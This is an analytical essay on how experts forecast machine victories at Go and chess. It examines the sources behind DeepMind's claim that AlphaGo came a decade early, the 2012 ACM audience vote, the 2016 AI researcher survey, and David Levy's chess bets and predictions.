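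Few people were better placed to answer than Coulom. He had written one of the two strongest commercial programs and developed methods that others in the field relied on. Silver and colleagues cite his early work on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by playing out many games, and his work on programs that learn to predict experts' moves. They also measured AlphaGo's strength with a rating system he had devised.

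He also had reason to be cautious. The program Zen had beaten a professional with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, and two years later Crazy Stone still needed four stones. Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who had worked on game programs together at the University of Alberta, described the same slowdown in *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, published in IEEE Spectrum in July 2014. They wrote that programs had improved dramatically after researchers adopted Monte Carlo methods around 2005, but that "over the past few years, progress has been slower".

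Levinovitz called Coulom's caveat wise and warned that "another ten years may prove too optimistic". Almost all the programmers he spoke to said computers would win eventually, but many Go players doubted it. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about the game, said it was an open question whether they ever would. In May 2014, Coulom's ten years was a fairly hopeful estimate. After AlphaGo, people quoted it to show how pessimistic the experts had been.

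A blog that excerpted the article two weeks later drew six comments. One reader predicted "never". Another thought ten more years "should do the trick", but found it hard to say because so little money went into Go research. A third, Alex Lamb, asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Lamb added that the approach "would not achieve state-of-the-art results". AlphaGo later combined both techniques with a search.

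Ten years from March 2014 ends in March 2024. If Coulom meant a win over any professional, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui nearly eight and a half years before that. If he meant a player of Yoda's standing or better, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight years before. His ten years was therefore between five and six and a half times the actual wait, which makes it at least as bad, by ratio, as Piet Hut's hundred. The ratio is a harsh measure for short forecasts, though, since Coulom's guess was off by about eight years and Hut's by about eighty.

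He also qualified his prediction with "maybe". If he meant an even chance of a win by 2024, with the same chance every year, he was allowing a 13 per cent probability of a win within two years (1 − 2^(−2/10)), so he had not ruled out an early win.

### Hsu's ten years, from 2007

Seven years before Coulom, Feng-hsiung Hsu had also predicted that Go would take ten years. Hsu was Deep Blue's chief engineer and had moved to Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he recalled Simon's ten-year prediction about chess and noted that the job had taken four times as long. He believed that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years", using Deep Blue's brute-force methods.

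Unlike Hut, Hsu showed his calculations. He argued that combining two standard ways of discarding bad moves early would reduce the number of choices at each turn to about its fourth root. With 200 legal moves a turn, looking 12 turns ahead would then lead to about 200³, or 8 million, final positions. Judging these positions takes the most computation, because the program must work out which stones are safe from capture. Hsu hoped that judging each one would require searching between a thousand and a million further positions, for a total of at most 8 trillion.

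He expected hardware to gain a factor of 100 in speed from better chips, another 100 from running 480 of them together, and a third 100 from ten more years of progress. Together, these gains would make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. His "gut feeling" was that a trillion positions a second would be enough, and at that speed the search above would take eight seconds.

Hsu's ten-year prediction from 2007 was accurate, as AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017. But he was wrong about the method. He wanted to search a million times faster than Deep Blue, whereas Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Levinovitz reported that Hsu also thought Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in a machine able to beat the best players, but AlphaGo used Monte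 Carlo tree search. In Hsu's defence, a version of AlphaGo without the random playouts still outperformed every other program, though the version that used them won at least 95 per cent of its games against the alternative versions.

His forecast would have been useful to anyone who needed only the date. But he derived that date from a method that nobody has ever used to build a champion, so it is hard to credit him with much more than luck. He also had a stake in the answer, since he was organising a student project to test his ideas. He was open about this, and wrote of the project's chances only that he "certainly wouldn't bet against it".

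In 2014 Levinovitz cited Hsu as a warning against ten-year predictions, because seven of the ten years had passed and no program was close. The warning was reasonable then but looks odd now, because a ten-year prediction for Go would have been right if made in about 2006, and Hsu made his in 2007. Coulom also said ten years, but he said it in 2014, which pointed to 2024. Two builders of famous programs gave the same figure seven years apart, which suggests that they chose it partly out of habit, and a forecaster who repeats "ten years" every year will eventually be right.

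### Bostrom's condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a third estimate of about a decade in his book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014. He wrote that Go programs had recently been improving by about one amateur grade, or dan, a year, and that if this continued they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". That again means 2024, about eight years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

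Bostrom's prediction was cautious given his own figures. A program that needs four stones against a professional and gains a grade a year should match the professional in about four years, although the last grades may well take longer than the earlier ones.

Bostrom's forecast assumed that the rate of progress would stay the same, and it did not. Silver and colleagues gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones, and AlphaGo, running on one machine, still won 77 per cent of the games. Four stones make up for about four grades, and on the researchers' scale a score of 79 per cent corresponds to roughly one grade more, so AlphaGo was about five grades stronger than Crazy Stone. The version that ran on many machines beat the single-machine version in 77 per cent of games, which brings the difference to about six grades. At Bostrom's rate of one grade a year, that is six years of progress, and it arrived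 within two years of his book. Some of the gain came from hardware, but the rate had clearly changed, so strictly speaking AlphaGo did not test his forecast.

### The decade in the announcements

DeepMind made its announcement on 27 January 2016, the day after a press conference in London. The claim that Go had been thought a decade away appeared in the *Nature* paper, in a post by David Silver and Hassabis on Google's research blog, in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, and in MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI Masters the Game of Go a Decade Earlier Than Expected*. Rosen reported a milder version from the press conference in *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*, and Conn gave her own version the next day. In March, after the first game against Lee Sedol, Elon Musk tweeted another version, which Hoffman reported in *Elon Musk Says Google Deepmind's Go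 Victory Is a 10-Year Jump*. Hassabis (2026) was still making the claim in *From games to biology and beyond*, which marked the tenth anniversary of the match.

| Version | Who expected it | How long | Event | Sources given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis at the press conference (Rosen) | Many researchers | Another five or 10 years | Beating a top human player | None |
| Silver and colleagues, *Nature* | Unstated | At least a decade | Beating a professional without handicap | Three |
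| Silver and Hassabis, Google's research blog | "Experts" | At least another 10 years | Beating one of the elite professionals | None |
| Scientific American | "Many" | At least another 10 years | Beating a champion | None |
| MIT Technology Review, headline | Unstated | A decade | Mastering Go | None |
| MIT Technology Review, text | Most Go players and game programmers | Several decades | Reaching the standard of a human expert | None |
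| Conn | "Most AI researchers" | Close to a decade | Beating some of the best players | None |
| Musk's tweet (Hoffman) | Experts in the field | 10 years | Winning a game against Lee Sedol | None |
| Hassabis, March 2026 | "Many experts" | A decade | Defeating a world champion | None |

Only the *Nature* paper cites sources, and two of its three are old: Schaeffer's 2000 survey of computer games and Müller's 2002 survey of computer Go. Anyone who wrote in those years that a win was at least a decade away was right, because AlphaGo's win came more than thirteen years after the later survey. Neither survey is evidence of what its author thought in 2015.

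Schaeffer had changed his mind by 2014. According to the contributor note at the end of that year's IEEE Spectrum article, he now found it plausible that a computer would soon beat Go's grandmasters. "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime," he said. The paper's sentence relies on what Schaeffer and Müller had written more than a decade earlier and does not cite the article they had published eighteen months before, so Coulom is the only recent source for the claim.

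The wording is also stronger than Coulom's. His "maybe ten years" was a rough central guess, meaning the event was about as likely to come sooner as later, while "at least a decade" makes ten years the minimum. The versions that say "another 10 years" also move the date from 2024 to 2026, if counted from January 2016. The headline about Google mastering Go "a decade earlier than expected" similarly overstates the gap, since AlphaGo was about eight and a half years early by Coulom's estimate.

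The predicted event also changed. In the paper it was beating a professional, which AlphaGo had done, but in the post on Google's research blog it was beating one of the "elite group of Go professionals". AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, who held only the second of the nine professional grades, and had yet to play Lee Sedol. A reader of the post could easily think that AlphaGo had already done what the experts thought was ten years off. In the other announcement, published the same day on Google's main blog, Hassabis made no claim about experts and wrote only that Go had so far "thwarted AI researchers".

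MIT Technology Review contradicted itself. Its headline said the win came a decade early, but the article said most players and programmers had believed, "just a couple of years ago", that it would take several decades. The article's claim does not match what Levinovitz heard from programmers at the time, and the article names nobody who believed this.

*Wired*'s 2016 report handled the prediction better than most, judging by the passage quoted in Irpan (2016). It named Coulom, dated his remark to early 2014 and explained the four-stone handicap, so readers could check the claim and see how old it was. But it left out his "maybe" and his dislike of predictions, and it changed winning without a handicap into beating "the best players".

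Conn asked several AI researchers for comment. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told her that "many experts were not expecting AI to crack Go in the next decade". Krakovna's impression of her colleagues may be accurate, but she did not say which experts she meant or what she had expected herself. Conn's own sentence about most AI researchers follows a calculation of how many sequences of moves Go allows, and begins "So it's no wonder". The size of the game explains why someone might have expected a long wait, but it isn't evidence of how many people did.

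Musk's tweet added no evidence, but it attached a famous name to the claim. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, as Hoffman noted. Hoffman's quotation of the tweet starts at "Experts", omitting the "Many" before it. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* later cited Musk for what experts in the field had thought, and mentioned his investment. The reference led to a DeepMind investor's description of unnamed experts, written six weeks after DeepMind had described them in much the same way.

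By March 2026 Hassabis was writing of "many experts", where DeepMind's page about AlphaGo has only "experts". This is an improvement, because it leaves room for experts who disagreed. But his claim that AlphaGo reached its goal a decade before many experts "thought possible" is stronger than anything Coulom said, since someone who guesses that a thing will probably take ten years may still think it possible in two.

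### Whether it was a fair summary

DeepMind's claim has decent support. In 2014, before anyone knew the result, Coulom and Bostrom both predicted in print that a win was about ten years away. Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, recalled a similar estimate on the day of the announcement. In *Google's AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player*, Kierulf (2016) wrote that he had expected such a win to be "at least five years away, more likely a decade". David Fotland, who had been writing Go programs since before Hut's prediction, told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". If someone had surveyed Go programmers in the summer of 2014, "about ten years" might well have been the most common answer.

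None of the announcements cites a poll of any kind. Coulom, Bostrom and Kierulf are only three people, one of them a philosopher and another speaking after the event. Schaeffer, who was at least as well qualified, thought a win might come soon, and the ten years Hsu had predicted were nearly over. With so few estimates on record, adding or removing one or two changes what experts appear to have thought.

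The date of the estimates is a bigger problem. Irpan, who had spent two semesters researching Monte Carlo tree search, wrote the day after the announcement that he found AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising". In December 2014 DeepMind had released an early version of a paper describing a neural network that chose moves in a few milliseconds without any search and matched the expert's move 55 per cent of the time. Clark and Storkey had released a similar but weaker result ten days earlier. Irpan thought the remaining step was obviously to combine such a network with a tree search without making the program too slow. He pointed out, in fairness to Coulom, that the *Wired* interview came before either paper, and called it "an unfortunate citation without context".

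Irpan was also speaking after the event, when it is easy to call a result unsurprising. Kierulf had been following Google's and Facebook's work on Go and still expected a longer wait. But Irpan is still right about the dates. A claim made in January 2016 about what experts had thought should rest on their views in 2015, after the new networks appeared, but the latest source in the *Nature* paper is from May 2014. DeepMind's own team knew the most in 2015, and its members are not among the "experts" in any of these versions.

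DeepMind had an interest in the claim, since a result looks more important the longer people expected to wait for it. Irpan made the general point that authors often benefit from playing up their research. The same blog post by Silver and Hassabis contains a smaller example. They wrote that AlphaGo's network predicted 57 per cent of human moves and that "the previous record before AlphaGo was 44%". In the *Nature* paper, 44 per cent is the best result "from other research groups". DeepMind's own network had already reached 55 per cent in December 2014, so most of the apparent jump had happened a year earlier.

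The claim credits "at least a decade" to experts in general and counts it from 2016, which is more than the sources support, though this does not make it dishonest. "Some leading programmers guessed in 2014 that it would take about ten years" would have been accurate and nearly as flattering.

Better evidence that experts underestimated AlphaGo comes from the same week. Scientific American asked Fotland and Schaeffer who would win AlphaGo's March match against Lee Sedol, and both picked Lee. "I think the pro will win," Fotland said, though he expected Lee to be shocked by the program's strength. Both men worked in the field, knew about the Fan Hui result and made their predictions six weeks before the match. AlphaGo won four games to one.

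## A show of hands in 2012 and a survey in 2016 retold as expert predictions

DeepMind's announcements cited no poll for what "experts" had thought, but two other claims about Go refer to real polls. One is that none of 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, foresaw in 2012 how soon a machine would win. That poll was a show of hands that did not record what the award winners thought. The other is that AI researchers said in 2015 that people would remain better at Go until 2027. That poll was a careful survey, but it was about a different and much harder task.

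### The vote in San Francisco

In June 2012 the ACM, which gives the Turing Award, held a two-day conference for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. The official programme (ACM, 2012) lists Ken Thompson on a panel about computer systems on the first afternoon. Thompson helped invent the Unix operating system and was a pioneer of computer chess, so he was a natural person to ask when computers would beat people at Go.

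Thompson replied with a story about chess. At a World Computer Chess Championship in about 1980, someone asked the participants whether a computer would ever beat the human world champion, and when. Thompson recalled that everyone else had been far too optimistic, while he had said 2011.

Thompson meant the story as a warning against optimism, but his own estimate was fourteen years too late, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone at that championship who named a year from 1984 to 2010 came closer, so he did better than the others only if they expected a machine champion within about three years.

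The moderator then put the Go question to the audience, starting at ninety years and going down by ten. More hands went up at fifty years, and a fair number of people chose ten. Only one man raised his hand for less than ten years, and people laughed. He explained that he was thinking of advances in areas such as facial expression analysis, so the problem was not purely logical, and the moderator joked that he sounded like a poker player.

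The man was right. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later, and Ke Jie within five years. His reason may also have been better than it sounded, because AlphaGo relied on a type of neural network that researchers had developed for recognising images, although it did not look at its opponents' faces.

### Thirty-three winners in an audience of a thousand

After AlphaGo's victories, an online summary presented the vote as a failure by the 33 Turing Award winners. Gianchandani (2012) had announced that number on the opening day, in *ACM Webcasting Turing Centenary Celebration Today, Saturday*. According to the programme, printed a month earlier, 34 had agreed to take part. *In Honor of Alan Turing*, in Communications of the ACM, later reported that 32 of the 39 living winners had come. Nobody seems to have recorded how many winners were in the room for the vote.

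Who else was voting matters more than the exact number. ACM (2012) put the audience at over 1,000 in a press release two days after the conference. Even if all 32 winners were present, they made up about 3 per cent of it. The rest included professors, people from industry and students, 70 of whom had scholarships to attend. Nobody counted the hands or noted how any of the winners voted.

The man who chose less than ten years was not one of the winners, so probably none of them raised a hand for that option. But many people in the audience never raised a hand. Some may have thought computers would need more than a century to master Go, and others may have had no opinion or not wanted to give one in public, so an award winner who never raised a hand did not make a prediction.

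The voters seem to have understood the question in different ways. If "fifty years" meant "within fifty years", anyone who raised a hand at fifty should already have raised it at ninety. But new hands went up at fifty, which suggests that some people took it to mean "about fifty years from now". Someone who read it that way and expected a machine to win in eight or nine years would have voted for ten, which was also Coulom's guess two years later. They might then have lowered their hand at "less than ten", thinking the moderator meant something much sooner. Some who voted for ten years may therefore have expected roughly what happened.

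It was also unclear whom a computer had to beat, since programs could already beat good amateurs in 2012.

The retelling added that the audience had done worse than random guessing. There were ten options, so one guess in ten should have been right, or about a hundred hands in a room of a thousand. This comparison depends on which time ranges the moderator offered. With only three options, such as under ten years, ten to a hundred, and over a hundred, a third of random guesses would have been right. The comparison also assumes that everyone voted, but many people did not.

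### How Thompson may have influenced the vote

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just heard. Thompson had told the audience his earlier estimate for chess, which was about thirty years. He was an authority on computer games, and he had also told them that the optimists had been wrong the last time. The moderator then started at ninety years, so people heard eight longer periods before they heard ten. Anyone who chose the shortest period had to disagree with Thompson in front of a thousand colleagues.

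All of this would have pushed the answers towards later dates, but nobody can say by how much. To measure the effect, someone would have had to ask a similar audience without telling the story first, or start at one year and count upwards. People who don't follow computer Go might have been just as pessimistic without Thompson's influence.

Zen's four-stone win that March, combined with Bostrom's rate of one grade a year, supported an earlier date of about 2016. The vote suggests that a large gathering of computer scientists did not expect a date that early, but it is weak evidence about people who worked on Go and almost none about the award winners as a group.

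### The claim about 2027

The second claim appears in Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017), an article about a survey of AI researchers. The article says the researchers predicted that AI would be better than humans at Go "by about 2027". It adds, "This was in 2015, remember", and says the job took "two years rather than 12". It cites this as evidence that the experts were "far from infallible".

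The text probably came from MIT Technology Review. *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, AI Impacts' list of press coverage of its survey, describes that magazine's article as arguing that forecasts of about forty years are suspect because they fall beyond the forecaster's working life. Robotics Law Journal makes the same argument. Business Insider reposted the magazine's article, so the claim about Go probably reached many more readers than it could have through a law journal.

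Robotics Law Journal gives the wrong year for the survey, which took place in 2016. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the organisers contacted everyone who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2015, NIPS and ICML, and the researchers answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* supports this, since the final version of the questionnaire is labelled "16-05-17". The journal gives the months of both conferences, so its writer presumably mistook the year of the conferences for the year of the survey.

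The one-year difference matters because AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, seven weeks before any researcher could have answered the survey. An answer from 2015 would have been a forecast of that result, but by May 2016 everyone who followed AI knew that a machine could beat one of the best Go players.

### What the researchers were asked about Go

The organisers knew about AlphaGo too, and wrote their question with it in mind. The大 task in the supplementary table of their paper is to "defeat the best Go players, training only on as many games" as those players have played. They told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, whereas Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. A program would therefore have to learn from about one two-thousandth as many games as AlphaGo.

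The question was therefore about how efficiently a machine can learn, and AlphaGo's victories could not settle it. It was also about when the task would be feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the definition that respondents saw: a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, even if it chose not to.

The survey had 352 participants, but each saw only four of its 32 tasks, chosen at random, and 42 answered the question about Go. Some of them estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two kinds of question should have led to the same forecast, but the forecasts differed.

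| Kind of question | Median answers | Even odds reached |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance? | 3.5, 8.5 and 19.5 years | Late 2024 |
| What chance within 10, 20 or 50 years? | 10, 25 and 60 per cent | Late 2050s |
| Both, combined in the paper | 17.6 years | About 2034 |

The date in the second row is a rough estimate that assumes the chance rises evenly between twenty and fifty years. The gap of more than thirty years between the first two rows comes from the form of the question and from differences among small groups of people. Throughout the survey, researchers who were asked for probabilities at fixed dates implied later arrivals than those who were asked for dates at fixed probabilities.

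To get the paper's figure of 17.6 years, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found where the average reached 50 per cent. The figure is therefore not the median researcher's answer.

None of these figures is 2027, and the origin of that date for Go remains unknown. The most likely explanation is that a writer copied the year for truck driving by mistake, but there is no proof of this. According to the paper's abstract, researchers expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027, and Robotics Law Journal repeats that date correctly two paragraphs before its claim about Go.

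Some journalists reported the question correctly. According to AI Impacts, ZDNet explained that the survey assumed equal practice for the human and the machine, and that AlphaGo had played far more games than any person. The blog Human Cusp instead said that AI had surpassed people at Go much faster than researchers predicted. This omits the condition of equal practice and, like the claim about 2027, turns a forecast about learning from few games into a failed forecast about winning.

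### Whether a machine has met the condition

*Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article by the writer Scott Alexander that graded all 32 tasks, listed the Go task as not yet achieved. No program appears to have met the condition since, although nobody seems to have published a similar check of the whole list between 2024 and 2026. Strictly, this does not settle the forecast, because the survey asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year. A laboratory might be able to train such a program but see no reason to try, now that programs trained on millions of games beat the best human players.

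If the task is still infeasible, the researchers who gave it even odds by late 2024 were slightly too optimistic, which is the opposite of the lesson Robotics Law Journal drew. Those who gave it a 10 per cent chance by mid-2026 did well, with a Brier penalty of only 0.1² = 0.01. It is too early to say much about the combined forecast, which gives even odds by 2034.

The survey's record on other tasks was reasonable. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that machines had achieved ten of the tasks, while the researchers' answers implied nine. The overall Brier score was 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 from answering "50 per cent" to everything. But the forecasts would have scored worse if the researchers had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, or to arrive sooner by the same factor. Levermore warned that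 some of the judgements were subjective and that accuracy over a few years may not carry over to longer forecasts.

The organisers asked the same Go question in 2022. Alexander gives 2032 as the new date for even odds, compared with late 2024 for the same kind of question in 2016. The date had become seven and a half years later in six years, so the task seemed slightly further away. Across all the tasks, the typical date had become three years later. Alexander suggests that people partly choose a number that sounds right for a hard problem, such as ten years, and would give much the same number whenever someone asked.

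### When a poll can count as expert opinion

The show of hands and the survey both produced elicited forecasts, but only the survey tells a reader whose opinions they were.

| | Show of hands, 2012 | Survey, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could answer | Anyone in an audience of over 1,000 | 1,634 authors from two conferences |
| Number of answers | Not counted | 352 in all, 42 about Go |
| Event | A computer beating people at Go | Beating the best players after training on no more games than they have played |
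| Setting | In public, just after Thompson had spoken | Confidential and online |
| Wording | One version, which people took in two ways | Two versions, for different people |

A poll can represent a profession only if its organisers define the profession in advance and then check whether respondents resemble non-respondents. About one in five of the researchers contacted for the 2016 survey took part. Grace and colleagues compared them with a random sample of non-respondents. The respondents had spent less time in the field, 8.6 years on average against 11.1, and had fewer citations. The organisers called these differences small, and they probably had little effect on the forecasts, since neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task.

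Where the respondents had studied made a much bigger difference. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave even odds of that happening within 30 years, and those with degrees from North America within 74. A survey that happened to reach more of one group could report a very different "expert opinion" without anyone changing their mind.

The organisers also need to test whether the wording of a question affects the answers. In the same survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, but at all jobs only within 122 years. The two events are nearly the same, so a reporter who quoted only one figure would mislead readers about how settled the researchers' views were. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues again randomly assigned participants different versions of the questions in a later survey of 2,778 people, reported in *Thousands of AI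 Authors on the Future of AI*. Each task in that survey received about 250 estimates, roughly six times as many as the Go question had in 2016.

A fair quotation of the result also includes how many people answered that question. For Go, it would be that in mid-2016, 42 machine-learning researchers together gave even odds that by about 2034 a program could beat the best players after training on no more games than those players had played. That is much less striking than a failed prediction about 2027. For the 2012 vote, it would be that when a moderator asked a large audience at a computing conference, only one person publicly chose less than ten years.

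Even a well-run survey can ask people about things they don't follow. In 2022 the respondents gave even odds that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series by 2027. According to Alexander, all three judges who assessed the milestone agreed that a program called Pluribus had reached that standard in 2019. The respondents had published at leading machine-learning conferences, but that did not mean they knew what poker programs could do. Few of the 42 who answered about Go are likely to have worked on the game, so they too may not have known what its programs could do.

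## The predictions that are seldom quoted

At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong chess players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Their median answer was about 2000, three years after Deep Blue's actual victory. Unlike most of the researchers who were asked about Go in 2016, they closely followed the programs in question. Their forecast is much less famous than Simon's prediction of ten years or Hut's of a hundred, perhaps because it was nearly right.

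In the newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), Jay Whitley copied predictions of when a computer would beat the world chess champion from a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn. Feng-hsiung Hsu, later Deep Blue's chief engineer, had answered 1994. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, had answered 2000, Levy 2014, and David Cahlander "never". The mean was 2005, but it leaves out Cahlander because "never" can't be averaged with a year. A median can include him by ranking "never" after all the other answers.

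The poll has weaknesses. The respondents were whoever had come to Edmonton, and Whitley seems to have estimated the median by eye. The question also didn't specify whether it meant a single game or a match, though Hyatt said he had understood it to mean a match.

By 1993 Hyatt had changed his mind. He had spent a couple of years studying how a program can tell whether a lone advanced pawn will win the game or be lost, and he now expected a computer champion between 2010 and 2020. Studying the difficulties had made his forecast worse, since his old answer was three years too late and his new one was at least thirteen. Another contributor, Paul Hsieh, guessed "1996 or so", which was only a year early, but he was willing to bet that the winner would not be Deep Blue.

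### Chess players in the 1960s

Several leading players had given their opinions decades earlier, and Winter reprints them from magazines and books. In April 1963 the *British Chess Magazine* reported that three grandmasters had disagreed on Moscow television about whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine.

Yuri Averbakh thought that in about 35 years scientists would be able to build a machine that could compete with masters and even grandmasters. That would have been around 1998, ten years after Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. If a careless retelling changed "compete with grandmasters" to "beat the world champion", his prediction would seem to be only a year off.

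Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, compared chess with music and said that a machine could not play better than a man. He gave no date. In April 2004 he used a computer to check a game he had considered one of his best, found "so many mistakes", and conceded that "the computer can outdo anyone now."

David Bronstein expected people and machines to have separate championships by 2000. He was right, as computers have had their own world championship since 1974. His answer is the least dramatic of the three, and the separation he expected explains why no program has held the human title.

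I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg wrote in 1963 that "in the absence of a fantastic superspeed electronic brain", humans were likely to keep the championship "for centuries to come". Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and was surely the kind of machine they had in mind, so its victory doesn't refute them. Without the condition, theirs would be a worse prediction than Hut's. They also wrote that a machine would one day play a highly skilful game.

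Answering a reader's question in *Boys' Life* in August 1968, Bobby Fischer said he thought a computer could eventually become champion, because "it can't be as hard as getting a man on the moon", and hoped it would not happen in his lifetime. Astronauts landed on the moon eleven months later. He was right that a computer could become strong enough, but that took another 28 years. When an interviewer asked Mikhail Botvinnik, another world champion, how many years it would take for computer chess to become a serious factor, he said only that the time when a machine would begin to play was "not far off".

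### Levy's bets

Fischer's column appeared the same month Levy made his bet. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), recorded in 2005, gives his account. Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, in a casual game at a party in Edinburgh during a workshop on machine intelligence. McCarthy told him that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy thought this "utter nonsense" and offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary of £895. Their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

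Nobody wrote the terms down, so the details depend largely on Levy's memory. In *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), he recalled Michie sitting a couple of feet away, but in 2005 he recalled about ten feet. The main facts do not depend on such details, because McCarthy and Michie later paid.

Seymour Papert joined the bet the following year with a stake of £250. He offered to bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy refused because he thought it unfair to Papert. Ed Kozdrowicki, who worked on a chess program called COKO, staked another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250, and made a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped develop.

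Levy defended the bet in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, the strongest program he had faced, and won 3½–1½. He nearly lost the first game, and he lost the fourth after choosing a risky opening to see what would happen. His score of 70 per cent corresponds to a rating difference of about 150 points (400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3)). Levy thought the true gap was more than 200, because he could have avoided the loss by playing safely.

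McCarthy sent his cheque with a friendly letter. He wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy and all the real progress had come from brute force. That explains his disappointment with the field, but his forecast was still wrong, since no program of either kind had won. Michie and Papert also paid, but Kozdrowicki did not.

Levy then bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that he would stay unbeaten for another five years. He won that bet too, beating Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. By then he could see the programs catching up, so he stopped betting and offered a prize instead, which *Omni* magazine raised to $5,000. Deep Thought won it on 12 and 13 December 1989, according to the wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*. Levy lost all four games, as he had predicted.

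McCarthy had predicted ten years and it took twenty-one, so he was wrong by a factor of about two. Papert, who had predicted five, was wrong by a factor of about four, the same as Simon. But the bet is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed, because only those who disagreed with Levy had a reason to join it.

### The prediction of 1997

Levy is also known for predicting the year of Deep Blue's victory. In *The Games Computers Play*, published by HuffPost in February 2016, he wrote that one of his articles had named 1997 as the year a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion. The article was "When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?", which dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists in a 1986 issue of the *ICCA Journal*. Levy had plotted how well programs performed against people each year, fitted a straight line, and extended it to the champion's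 level.

But Whitley reported from the 1991 book that the line had reached that level in 1994. Both dates come from retellings of the 1986 article, and Levy gave his after he knew the answer. A rough check favours the earlier date. In *The intelligent gamer* (Levy, 1984), he put the best programs at just above 1600 on the US rating scale in 1974, about 1850 in 1978 and 2203 in 1983. A straight line through those figures rises about 66 points a year and reaches 2900, roughly Kasparov's level on that scale, in 1994. Levy probably plotted other results as well, so this check is not conclusive.

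Levy soon stopped believing the quoted prediction, whichever year it gave. In Edmonton in 1989, three years after the article, he predicted 2014 instead. He also told the Computer History Museum that he had not expected Deep Blue to win in 1997, because for so many years people had predicted faster progress than came. His 1989 prediction was wrong by seventeen years, compared with at most three for the quoted one.

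His earlier opinions had varied just as much. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him as speculating in 1973 that no program would become an International Master before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1988, Deep Thought was playing above International Master level, although programs were not eligible for the title.

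In a 1979 *Omni* interview, reprinted by Afflictor, Levy was "absolutely sure" that a computer would eventually become champion, and he was right. But he badly overestimated how much faster computers would become. He thought it almost inevitable that they would be 100,000 or even a million times faster within a decade. According to Rocks's February 1989 newspaper column, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, the top chess programs of the late 1970s examined about 4,000 positions a second and Deep Thought about 700,000, a gain of 175 times. Even Deep Blue, eighteen years after the interview, was only about 50,000 times as fast as the late-1970s programs.

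In the 1984 article, Levy also made four predictions for 1994. The first, that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game, came true in 1988. He also predicted that a program would play bridge as well as a strong club player, and that fewer than 1 per cent of home computer owners would be able to beat the best program for their machines at their favourite game. Neither prediction is precise enough to score. The fourth, that no program would play Go "at anything above beginner level", failed, since Katja Grace estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987.

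In 2016 Levy said he had correctly predicted that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He may have made that prediction somewhere other than the 1984 article. If he was thinking of that article, he had replaced its failed prediction with a much safer one.

Levy had already reviewed the chess forecasts in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (Levy, 1997), which appeared in the *ICCA Journal* after Deep Blue's victory. He checked how accurate two decades of predictions had been, then compared these educated guesses with extrapolations from the number of positions programs examined per second and from their yearly gain in playing strength. Rather than rank Deep Blue first because it had won, he concluded that it belonged among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

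### The builders' forecasts

People who built chess machines tended to expect success too soon. Rocks reported that Hans Berliner had confidently predicted a program stronger than Kasparov within three years. A month later The Spectator (1989) gave Berliner's figure as four. Those figures imply a date of 1992 or 1993, which was four or five years too early. Rocks also described Berliner as the head of the Deep Thought project, which would make this a forecast from inside the project, but the team wrote that the professors who worked on computer chess at Carnegie Mellon had no connection with it.

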